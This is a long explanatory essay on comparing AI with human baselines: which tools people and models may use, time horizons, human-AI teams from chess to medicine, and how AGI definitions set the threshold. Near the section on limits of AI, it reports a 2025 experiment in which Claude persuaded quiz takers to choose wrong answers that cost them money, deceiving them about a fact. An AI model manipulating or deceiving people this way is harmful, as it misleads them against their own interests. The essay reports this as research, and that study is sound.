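When tested with tools, Claude Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests. It could use up to 3 million tokens in total, condensing its working text every 50,000 tokens. Three million tokens is roughly 2.2 million words, which would take a person about 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A person taking the test with the same tools and a two-hour limit would therefore have far less opportunity to use them.

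Web access creates another problem, because the exam's questions and answers are online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. A second Claude model read the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer online, and confirmed cases counted as wrong. A fair human test with web access would need the same blocklist and a similar check on people's browsing.

The exam's makers tried to exclude questions that a search could answer. They looked for questions that a model got right only with a search engine, checked these by hand, and removed any that were easy to find online. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models lists the exam under "Agentic search", next to a test of online research. Developers can use the same 2,500 questions to test knowledge or research, depending on which tools they switch on.

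The software around a model is also a kind of tool. It controls how the model reads files, what it remembers and when it stops. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested models on GAIA with two such programs. GPT-4.1 scored nearly the same with both (49.7% and 50.3%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% with one and 37.0% with the other. Claude was set to reason for longer in the higher-scoring run, so the program may not explain the whole difference.

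### Getting either answer from one set of scores

Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam both without tools and with them. But someone who compared GPT-5.5 with tools (52.2%) to Opus 4.8 without them (49.8%) would put GPT-5.5 ahead. The same trick works between people and models, and there even the two fair comparisons can disagree. These scores are invented:

| | Without tools | With tools |
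|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 70 |
| Model | 55 | 65 |

The model scores 15 points higher than people when neither has tools, but 5 points lower when both do. Tools raise people's scores by 30 points and the model's by only 10. This could happen if people mostly lacked facts that they could look up, while the model could already supply most of those facts without tools.

Results are still more extreme when only one side has tools. A company advertising the model can compare the model's 65 with tools to people's 40 without them, and report a lead of 25 points. A sceptic can compare people's 70 with tools to the model's 55 without them, and report that the model is 15 points behind. Neither has falsified a score, but a reader who sees only one pair of scores can't tell who had tools.

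Burnell and colleagues recommend tool parity, which rules out comparisons where only people or only the model can use tools. The two remaining comparisons, with tools for both or for neither, give different results. Suppose the model has been gaining five points a year under both conditions and continues to do so, while people's scores stay the same. Then it drew level with people three years ago in the comparison without tools and will draw level next year in the comparison with them, so the choice of baseline moves the date of human-level AI by four years.

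A comparison can be informative even when only one side has tools. On GPQA, the non-experts had web access and the models usually did not. If a model outscores people who had a tool it lacked, giving it that tool is unlikely to reverse the result.

### When zooming in counts as a tool

Small details of a test can act like tools even when nobody thinks of them as tools. *HumanVQA*, whose audit found that only one of 101 reports stated a time limit, also describes an experiment using 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks, each reduced to two possible answers. The experiment varied how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first. The scores below come from 100 online participants.

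| What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Image for 80 milliseconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| Question, then the image for 80 milliseconds | 68.7% |
| Image for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
| Question, then the image for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat people who saw the image only briefly and didn't know the question in advance, but only 6 beat people who had more time and knew the question. Knowing the question in advance raised people's scores by 5.2 points when they could take their time, but by only 1.8 when they saw the image briefly.

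V* is a benchmark about small details in large images, with a published human score of 98.95%. In the experiment, people with unlimited time scored 60.6%, where guessing would have given 50%. They saw each image at a fixed size, between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide, and couldn't zoom in, so they may have been unable to see the details. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models of one type answered correctly, while at most two of five people did in any condition.

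The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the published one covers the whole benchmark in its original format and the experiment used only 96 of its questions. But the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points, especially since the experiment offered only two answers per question, which should have made it easier. Zoom is a basic tool that anyone viewing a photograph on a phone has. Without it, people might appear to see worse than a model only because their picture was smaller.

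### Measuring AI in hours of human work

For longer tasks, researchers often measure models against the time people take instead of the scores people get. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR records how long skilled people take to do each of a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer for people. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is the time people need, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes or fail after five minutes.

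METR aimed to have people work in the same computing environment as the AI agents. But people's tools affect a time horizon differently from a test score, because they change the scale itself. Suppose METR had timed people without AI, and that AI assistance would have made every one of them three times faster on every task. The success rates here are invented:

| Time for a person without AI | Time for a person with AI | Model's success rate |
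|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 hour | 80% |
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 4 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 35% |

The model's horizon is 12 hours by the first column and 4 hours by the second, although it does the same tasks with the same success in both cases. Someone who reads that AI can do "a 12-hour job" needs to know whether that means 12 hours for a programmer in 2020 or for one with a current coding assistant, who might do the same job much faster.

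If the speed-up from AI stayed at three times, measuring against people with AI would divide every horizon by three, and the growth rate would stay the same. But AI assistants are also improving. Suppose that over three years the horizon measured against people without AI rises from 12 to 24 to 48 hours, while the speed-up from AI rises from three to four to six times. Measured against people with AI, the same models' horizon rises from 4 to 6 to 8 hours, so it only doubles instead of quadrupling.

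It is unrealistic to assume that AI speeds up every task equally, since it helps most with the tasks it does well. If people could use the model being tested, a 20-hour task would take them perhaps ten minutes once the model learned to do it, because they would only have to hand it over and look at the result. Yampolskiy's complaint about cheating describes the same problem for test scores.

A dated baseline avoids the problem here too, but an employer deciding whether to hire someone this month would learn more from how long a person with today's tools takes.

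METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, shows why the time allowed also matters. It gave human experts and AI agents the same problems in machine-learning research. The agents did better when both had a short time, but people gained more from extra hours and overtook them. Those agents are now outdated, but the method is still good because a single time limit would have shown only one of these results.

OpenAI's GDPval is closer to ordinary employment. It compares AI's work on tasks from 44 occupations with documents and other files that experienced professionals produced. The professionals could use their usual software, so the baseline is much closer to people with tools than to people without them. Artificial Analysis runs a version in which models can browse the web and use a computer's command line, and ranks the models by blindly comparing their results in pairs. This ranking can show which model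 does better work, but to place people on the same scale, their files would have to be compared too.

### People who could use Claude Code

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026) openly gave its human testers an AI assistant. The benchmark tests whether AI can build other AI agents for businesses. The builder has to question a simulated client, who reveals the details only when asked, and then design, program and test an agent. Seven tasks cover work such as checking invoices, preparing slides and serving bank customers. The researchers score the finished agent on cases its builder has never seen.

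In a study by Srivastava and colleagues, two people did each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The study compared them with Opus 4.8 building alone in the researchers' own program, with a three-hour limit. The AI score is the average of three successful attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | The two people, with Claude Code | Opus 4.8 alone |
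|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45 and 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for policy violations | 0.43 and 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 and 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from customer records | 0.51 and 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking customer service | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, the 14 human attempts scored 0.58 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.54. The better attempt at each task averaged 0.66 and the weaker one 0.49, so Opus 4.8 is above or below human level depending on which attempts it is compared with. Two people per task are too few to say much about applied scientists in general. Leaving out the model's failed attempts also favours the AI, since a client relying on a single attempt would sometimes have received nothing usable.

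This is the kind of human-plus-AI baseline Yampolskiy objected to, because people could use the model they were competing against. Even so, both people scored lower than Opus 4.8 alone on the slides task. They may not have given Claude Code enough of the work, or it may have suited this task less well than the researchers' program did. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much Claude Code helped people, and measuring that would require trials designed for the purpose.

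The people's one clear advantage was in drawing out the client's requirements. They uncovered 83%, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the newer Claude Opus 5, the best of the models tested. Asking a client the right questions requires no special equipment, so differences in tools probably explain little of this gap.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models in different software. They scored each test case by the worst result from three attempts at building the agent. GPT-5.5 got 11.9% in the researchers' program and 33.3% in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 5 got 55.7% in the researchers' program and 59.1% in Claude Code. The companies' programs tended to use more tokens and didn't follow the same limits, so the models had a larger budget as well as different tools. Even so, a study that tested GPT-5.5 only in the researchers' program would have reported about a third of the score it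 could get in Codex.

### What a report on a human baseline should include

Most of these problems would do less harm if readers knew the conditions, but often they don't. More than a quarter of the 101 reports audited for *HumanVQA* give a human score without stating how many people it is based on. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, describes a similar problem, citing a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues. Developers may report that a model scores "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were.

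Under STREAM's checklist, developers who report a human baseline should describe who the people were and how they found them, give the people's results, and explain any differences between the human test and the AI test. They should also say how they got people to perform at their best, including the time and resources they allowed. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another comparison for the model. For Humanity's Last Exam, that might be the rate at which experts disagree with the official answers.

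Changing a benchmark's format can make an existing human score useless for comparison with a model's. OpenAI changed one biology benchmark, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model, to make the test harder and more realistic. In the image experiment, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when the researchers gave them the original two to five answer choices instead of only two. A model that took the harder version could appear below human level only because people had taken the easier one.

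*HumanVQA* goes further than STREAM by recommending how to run the test as well as what to report. For questions about images, people should read the question first, take as long as they like and choose from the same answers as the model. If details matter, people should be able to zoom in, or researchers should report that the screen limited their score. These defaults are sensible for comparing a person with a model that receives the image and question together, but they would be wrong for a study of what drivers notice at a glance.

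STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could meet every requirement while comparing a model that had a search engine with people who didn't, provided it disclosed this. That would still be an improvement, because readers could discount the comparison or repeat it under fairer conditions. Reporting practice fell short of STREAM when the standard was new. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable differences. It identified the conditions under which developers had tested their models as a weak area across the industry.

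Reports also need to be more exact about AI. "Internet access" was a fairly clear description when Mialon and colleagues tested people on GAIA. In 2026 it could mean reading web pages, reading the AI-written answer above the search results, or pasting the whole question into a chatbot. AppSci-Bench names the assistant and the model, Opus 4.8, that people could use, so another team could repeat the test while that model remains available. A report on people working without AI should state whether AI summaries in search results were switched off and how the researchers checked that nobody had a chatbot open on a phone.

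## Trials of people working with AI against AI alone

People working with an AI can score below the AI alone if they overrule it when it is right. The human-plus-AI baseline assumes that they do at least as well as the AI, since they could copy its answers. When they score lower, the AI beats even this baseline, which Yampolskiy called cheating.

### Chess players with computers

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to the IBM computer Deep Blue. He then promoted "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was to combine the best of people and machines and produce the highest level of chess ever played. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played six games this way in León, Spain, and tied 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, so the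 computers may have cancelled much of his advantage.

A 2005 online tournament went further and let entrants use any help, including computers, books and grandmasters. The table gives some scores from the main event, taken from ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Hydra was a purpose-built chess machine that many people expected to win.

| Entry | Who or what was playing | Score out of 8 |
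|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs with three computers | 6.5 |
| V_Dobrov | A grandmaster's team with computers | 5.5 |
| Ares01 | Hydra with 32 processors and some human intervention | 4 |
| Zor_champ | Hydra with 16 processors and no human | 3.5 |

ZackS then beat the grandmaster's team 2.5–1.5 in the final. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of their opponents. But Stephen had played over 10,000 games with chess programs online. In a passage quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, Kasparov credited their "better process" with beating both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their computers less well.

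The result is good evidence that using a chess program well is a different skill from playing chess well. It is weaker evidence about what the amateurs added to their machines, because their three computers did not also compete alone. Eight games is also a very small sample, the larger Hydra was running software installed two days before the event, and ZackS used programs other than Hydra.

Machines soon did better without human partners. In the sixth tournament of the series, a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first among 112 participants in the preliminary stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). In 2017 a program playing alone won another freestyle event, and the best human-computer team came third.

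Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, because players have days to think about a move and may use computers throughout. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd by a margin of two, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. A few years earlier, Edwards could still win by finding strong moves that the programs had missed. Then programs based on neural networks became available, and strong events began to end without a win. In the 34th final, which started in December 2024, players had finished 54% of the games by August 2026, and all of them were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

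A run of draws means that a correspondence chess player today would probably score the same by always playing the program's first choice. The players may still add something, but if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts suspect, even a real contribution might no longer change the result. The assumption behind the human-plus-AI baseline holds in chess mainly because good players have learned when not to override the program.

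### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

Most people have had much less practice with AI than correspondence players have had with chess programs. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, which the paper reports on a common scale, Hedges' *g*. A *g* of 0.5 means that one side scored half a standard deviation higher than the other.

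| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks where people choose between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks where people create something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the person and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, such as judging whether a hotel review is fake. In creative tasks, the pair did slightly better than either partner alone, but there were only 34 comparisons and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

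The last row of the table matters most for the human-plus-AI baseline. Where the AI alone was better than the people alone, people using the AI scored about half a standard deviation below it. They would have matched it if they had copied every answer. So the assumption failed, on average, in exactly the cases where someone might want to say that the AI had passed human level. Where people were better than the AI, they improved their scores by using it, which raised the score the AI had to beat.

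Most of these experiments used older, specialised AI. An update covers only generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

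Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. The agents could also have made mistakes, though a Claude model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. A bigger limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. Review takes months or years, so the newest models are largely missing.

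### Doctors, programmers and consultants

In a randomised trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and the other half could use only the reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so it outscored both groups. The researchers wrote the prompts for GPT-4 when it worked alone, and most doctors probably prompted it less skilfully.

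Trials of office work usually don't test AI working alone. Margondai and colleagues list several such trials. Cui and others studied 4,867 software developers in 2025 and found that those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with junior developers gaining most. In a 2025 trial by Becker and others, experienced developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Dell'Acqua and others found in 2023 that on work suited to AI, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct.

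An employer can use these trials to decide whether to buy the AI, at least as it was at the time, but not to find out whether the AI would have done as well without the staff. In AppSci-Bench's human study, everyone worked with AI, so the study can't show how well people would have done without it.

### Why people fall short of their own AI

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments by Cabrera and others that differed only in the task. Both used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. The last column shows how often at least one partner would be right, calculated on the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated.

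| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People working with the AI came close to the ceiling on the birds, but on the reviews they finished four points below the AI alone and 19 below the ceiling. On the same assumption, when exactly one partner was right, people chose the right answer about 86% of the time for birds and about 60% for reviews. They would have reached 69% on those reviews by always siding with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain why people finished below the AI on the reviews, even though its help raised their score by more there (14 points) than on the birds (nine points).

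*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) uses "synergy gap" for the difference between what people and AI could achieve together and what they do achieve. The size of the gap depends on how well people are assumed to know when the AI is right. On hotel reviews, someone who always knew whether they or the AI was right would reach 88%. Someone who knew only that the AI was right more often than they were could do no better than follow it every time, which would give 73%. By that more realistic standard, the participants lost four points by misjudging when to trust the AI. They could have gained the other 15 points only if they had some indication of where the AI goes wrong.

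Most experiments give people little chance to find such clues. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition. When the AI explained its advice, people working with it did better than the better of the two alone if they got feedback (*g* = +0.30), but worse if they didn't (*g* = −0.31). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and without feedback a person has no way to discover the mistake.

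The first of these figures rests on only 24 comparisons and could be due to chance. No study in the set gave feedback to only some of its participants, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the averages as a fixed limit on what people can do with AI. Stephen, for example, got feedback from each of his 10,000 games with chess programs.

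People can also rely too much on AI. A 2024 study by Chen and Chan, which Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Position*, found that non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. But experts did worse when the model wrote the drafts, because they stuck too closely to its text. Bansal and others found in 2021 that the most accurate AI is not necessarily the best one to work with, since people may find its mistakes harder to predict.

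Checking also takes time. Suppose an AI drafts contracts and gets 95 in 100 right, and a lawyer needs an hour to check each one. Finding all five bad contracts takes 100 hours, or 20 hours per mistake. If the AI improves to 99 in 100, the lawyer spends 100 hours to find one. As the AI improves, each correction takes more time, and signing without reading becomes more tempting. Whether checking is still worthwhile depends on how much a bad contract would cost.

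One way round this is to decide beforehand who does what. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends settling which partner has shown more skill at each task, when to accept the AI's advice automatically and when a person must review it. It also suggests collecting each partner's answer before they see the other's, to keep people from just adopting the AI's view. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, although the studies that did so may have differed in other ways.

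### Two predictions about the limits of AI

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions about geopolitical forecasting and about persuading people to act against their own interests. In both, they compare AI alone with trained people using simple tools, not with people using AI.

The essay criticizes existing persuasion tests for requiring too little of the person being persuaded. In one study of dangerous capabilities, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others were asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion.

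A 2025 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. People took an online quiz that paid for correct answers, while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude succeeded more often than the human persuaders, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money.

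This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. The persuaders were ordinary participants without training who were meant to be working without AI, and the sums of money were small. The quiz takers also thought they were choosing the answer that paid, so Claude had deceived them about a fact. Convincing people to do something they know will hurt them is harder, and researchers can't ethically test that with high stakes. The essay also doesn't specify how much to allow for people's limited patience. An AI that wins because it can keep arguing after people tire has still beaten them in one sense, which may be the sense that matters to the victim.

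The forecasting prediction is based on the idea that chance limits everyone's accuracy. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 80%. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over many such events, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.22, so most of the error is unavoidable, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. But it would take about 660 independent events of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so it is hard to tell whether a forecaster is near the limit or somewhat worse.

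In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, were still more accurate than the best model on its benchmark. It didn't test people who could consult the models. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about today's models. Even if AI has since moved ahead, Narayanan and Kapoor could call its lead too small to be meaningful. They say they are unsure how much allowance to make for poor calibration, such as giving an 80% chance to things that happen 70% of the time.

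Neither people nor AI did well on one recent question outside politics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that just before a proof appeared in November 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one in about 2035. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. A single surprise can't show who forecasts better, but it suggests that neither had reached the limit that chance places on accuracy.

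### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it working with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is correct, and a computer has checked every step.

In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He had them try to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, then guided them to the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

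He gives one example. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for function fields, number systems that behave in some ways like the whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Stepanov, counts how many times over a function equals zero at a point. This count has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude looked at imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* operations for a sum running up to *X*, which means a thousand in a row for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

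The facts in Alpöge's account all fit two descriptions of this achievement, depending on the baseline. It is a human achievement if the baseline is people working with AI, because a mathematician used the best tool available. Claude can't have exceeded human level in that case, since the baseline includes Alpöge working with Claude. Under any baseline that excludes AI, it looks like an AI achievement with a human guide, because mathematicians with paper, libraries and computers had failed for 167 years and Claude supplied steps that left one of them in awe.

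In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the human deserves much of the credit. He writes that the proof needed months of extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found it alone. He adds that the proof relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on its human-built library of over two million lines of mathematics. He concludes that AGI has not arrived, since an AGI would not have needed the mathematician's guidance.

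That conclusion follows only if AGI has to work without help. Few mathematicians could have proved the hypothesis alone either, and nobody had. If Marcus is right about the guidance, Claude alone is less capable than Alpöge with Claude, but it may still be much more capable than Alpöge without Claude, or any other mathematician without AI.

Testing each partner without the other would give a better answer than arguing about credit. The long record of failed attempts shows roughly what happens without AI, although the mathematician Alessandro Masullo has a separate 940-page attempt that he says is far from ready. Testing Claude without Alpöge would mean giving the same version the same problem and the same amount of computing, without his hints. Later versions would be unsuitable because they may have been trained on the proof. Other mathematicians could also try guiding the same version,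 to find out whether success depended on Alpöge or just on somebody competent. Even then, the test would cover only one problem, and one that became famous because the partnership succeeded.

### Testing AI with people on purpose

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual practice of testing AI against people steers developers towards replacing workers. They want researchers to ask how much more a person can achieve with an AI, and to reward abilities that tests of AI alone don't measure, such as asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty and helping the user learn. They point out that safety researchers already do something similar when they test how much an AI would help a person build a weapon.

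They would keep solo tests. A self-driving car, for example, has to be safe by itself, even though it shares the road with human drivers. They plan to screen every model alone, try out promising ones with simulated users, and save tests with real people for systems close to release. They accept that simulated users probably lack the biases and tiredness of real ones. A more basic problem is that an AI working with a simulated person is two AIs, so the result can't show what people contribute.

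Their first proposed benchmark would use real problems from open-source software. Some developers would work alone, some would work alongside an AI, and some would hand it work and come back later. The AI would also attempt the problems alone. This design would fill the gap in the software trials and allow every comparison the human-plus-AI baseline needs. The researchers would also record how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI, and test their unaided skills before and after.

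Such a benchmark still needs a rule for ranking models. Suppose one model scores 90 alone and 91 with a person, and another scores 70 alone and 85 with a person. An employer would choose the first because the resulting work is better. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about replacing people is a reason to prefer the second, which gives its user far more to do. Ranking by joint score alone would still reward models that hardly need the person.

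The results will also depend on who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers need to measure how skilled participants are at working with AI, and recommend doing this first. Expertise in the task is not a safe substitute for this skill, since selecting the strongest chess players in 2005 would have excluded Cramton and Stephen.

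## How definitions, surveys and safety rules set the AGI threshold

People who define AGI rarely say which tools the humans in their definition may use. Readers usually have to infer this from a word or two, such as "workers", "skilled" or "typically", and what they infer can determine whether a particular AI qualifies.

### Unaided machines against human workers

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". Its 2016 and 2022 surveys defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider whether such machines are feasible rather than whether anyone has adopted them.

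"Unaided" describes the machines, and most naturally means that no person helps them. The definition doesn't mention the workers' tools. Accountants use spreadsheets at work, so most respondents probably had people with ordinary tools in mind. Whether they also imagined the accountants using AI assistants may depend on the year they were picturing.

That matters because the machines have to be both better and cheaper. Suppose the accountant may use the newest AI and copies its work. The AI alone is cheaper, since nobody has to pay the accountant, but its work is identical, so it isn't better. If workers may use AI in this way, high-level machine intelligence could never arrive. If the definition instead required work that was "as good and cheaper", it would arrive once workers could no longer improve on the AI's work.

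*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's forecast. Asked separately when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, the researchers gave a 50% date of 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions compared unaided machines with human workers, so tools can't explain the 69-year gap. It seems to come from whether researchers were thinking about tasks or whole jobs. The forecasts are also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

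### Valuable work, skilled adults and typical people

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses AGI to mean systems with a high degree of autonomy that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People normally use tools in paid work, so this definition too suggests comparing AI with people who have tools. If those tools include the newest AI, "outperform" creates the same difficulty as "better". But the charter sets a lower bar by requiring this for "most" work rather than "every task".

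*Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), objects that the charter leaves out abilities with no clear price, such as artistic creativity. According to *A Definition of AGI*, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered testing whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. With no comparison to humans, this test avoids the question of whether people should have tools, but narrow products such as the iPhone also make billions.

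Morris and colleagues propose a series of performance levels instead of one threshold. An AI reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
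| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" says that "Competent AGI" fits many earlier definitions best, but it matches OpenAI's charter with "Exceptional AGI". An AI as good as the median professional could therefore be AGI by one well-known definition and far short of it by another, whatever tools people have.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people compared with AI should have tools, including AI-powered ones, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They say comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would not be very informative, because the car would be replacing a driver who has some. This baseline is sensible for a practical decision, but it rises whenever the safety aids improve.

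The examples of narrow AI in "Levels of AGI" are less neutral about tools. The paper rates the chess program Stockfish as superhuman, and the writing aid Grammarly as at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults. These ratings make sense only if the people in the comparison don't have the program being tested, since otherwise they could copy its output.

The same paper also ranks ways of using AI by how much the person leaves to the AI, which could help examiners describe a baseline. At the lowest level that involves AI, the person "fully controls" the task and uses AI only for mundane parts, as with a search engine, a grammar checker or a translation app. At the next level, the AI does more substantial work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. An examiner could allow the first kind of use and forbid the second. That would be stricter than Fridman's rule, which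 allows any AI that obeys, but harder to enforce, because the same chatbot can correct punctuation or write a whole essay.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and worked on the paper, has long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He now calls this "minimal AGI", to distinguish it from an AI that could also match the most exceptional human achievements. Morris and colleagues point out that the description doesn't specify which tasks or which people count.

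The definition of minimal AGI doesn't settle which tools count either, and here tools affect both which tasks are on the list and how well people do them. Almost any adult can multiply 317 by 913 with a phone, but few can without a phone or a pencil. If those tools don't count, this isn't something people can typically do, and an AI that failed at it could still be a minimal AGI. The makers of the imaginary AI in Yampolskiy's story gave this excuse.

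For more than a decade, Legg has expected AGI around 2028, far earlier than the surveyed researchers' estimate of 2047. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since doing what people typically can do is much easier than outperforming workers at everything.

### Testing the model's own memory

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They divide cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision, each worth 10% of the score. An AI that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025.

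Hendrycks and colleagues decide test by test which tools the AI may use:

| Test | Tools for the AI |
|---|---|
| Common sense | None |
| Arithmetic, with numbers of up to five digits | None |
| Working memory for text | None |
| Long-term memory for new information | None, and the AI must answer in a new session |
| Current affairs | Web search |

Hendrycks and colleagues usually switch tools off so that they can measure an ability directly, without another ability making up for its absence. They call such substitutes "capability contortions". Searching for facts before answering, for example, may hide that a model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting memory of its own experiences. Another contortion is pasting a whole project into the prompt each time because the model can't remember it from the day before. They argue that this is expensive and breaks down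 on work that takes days or weeks.

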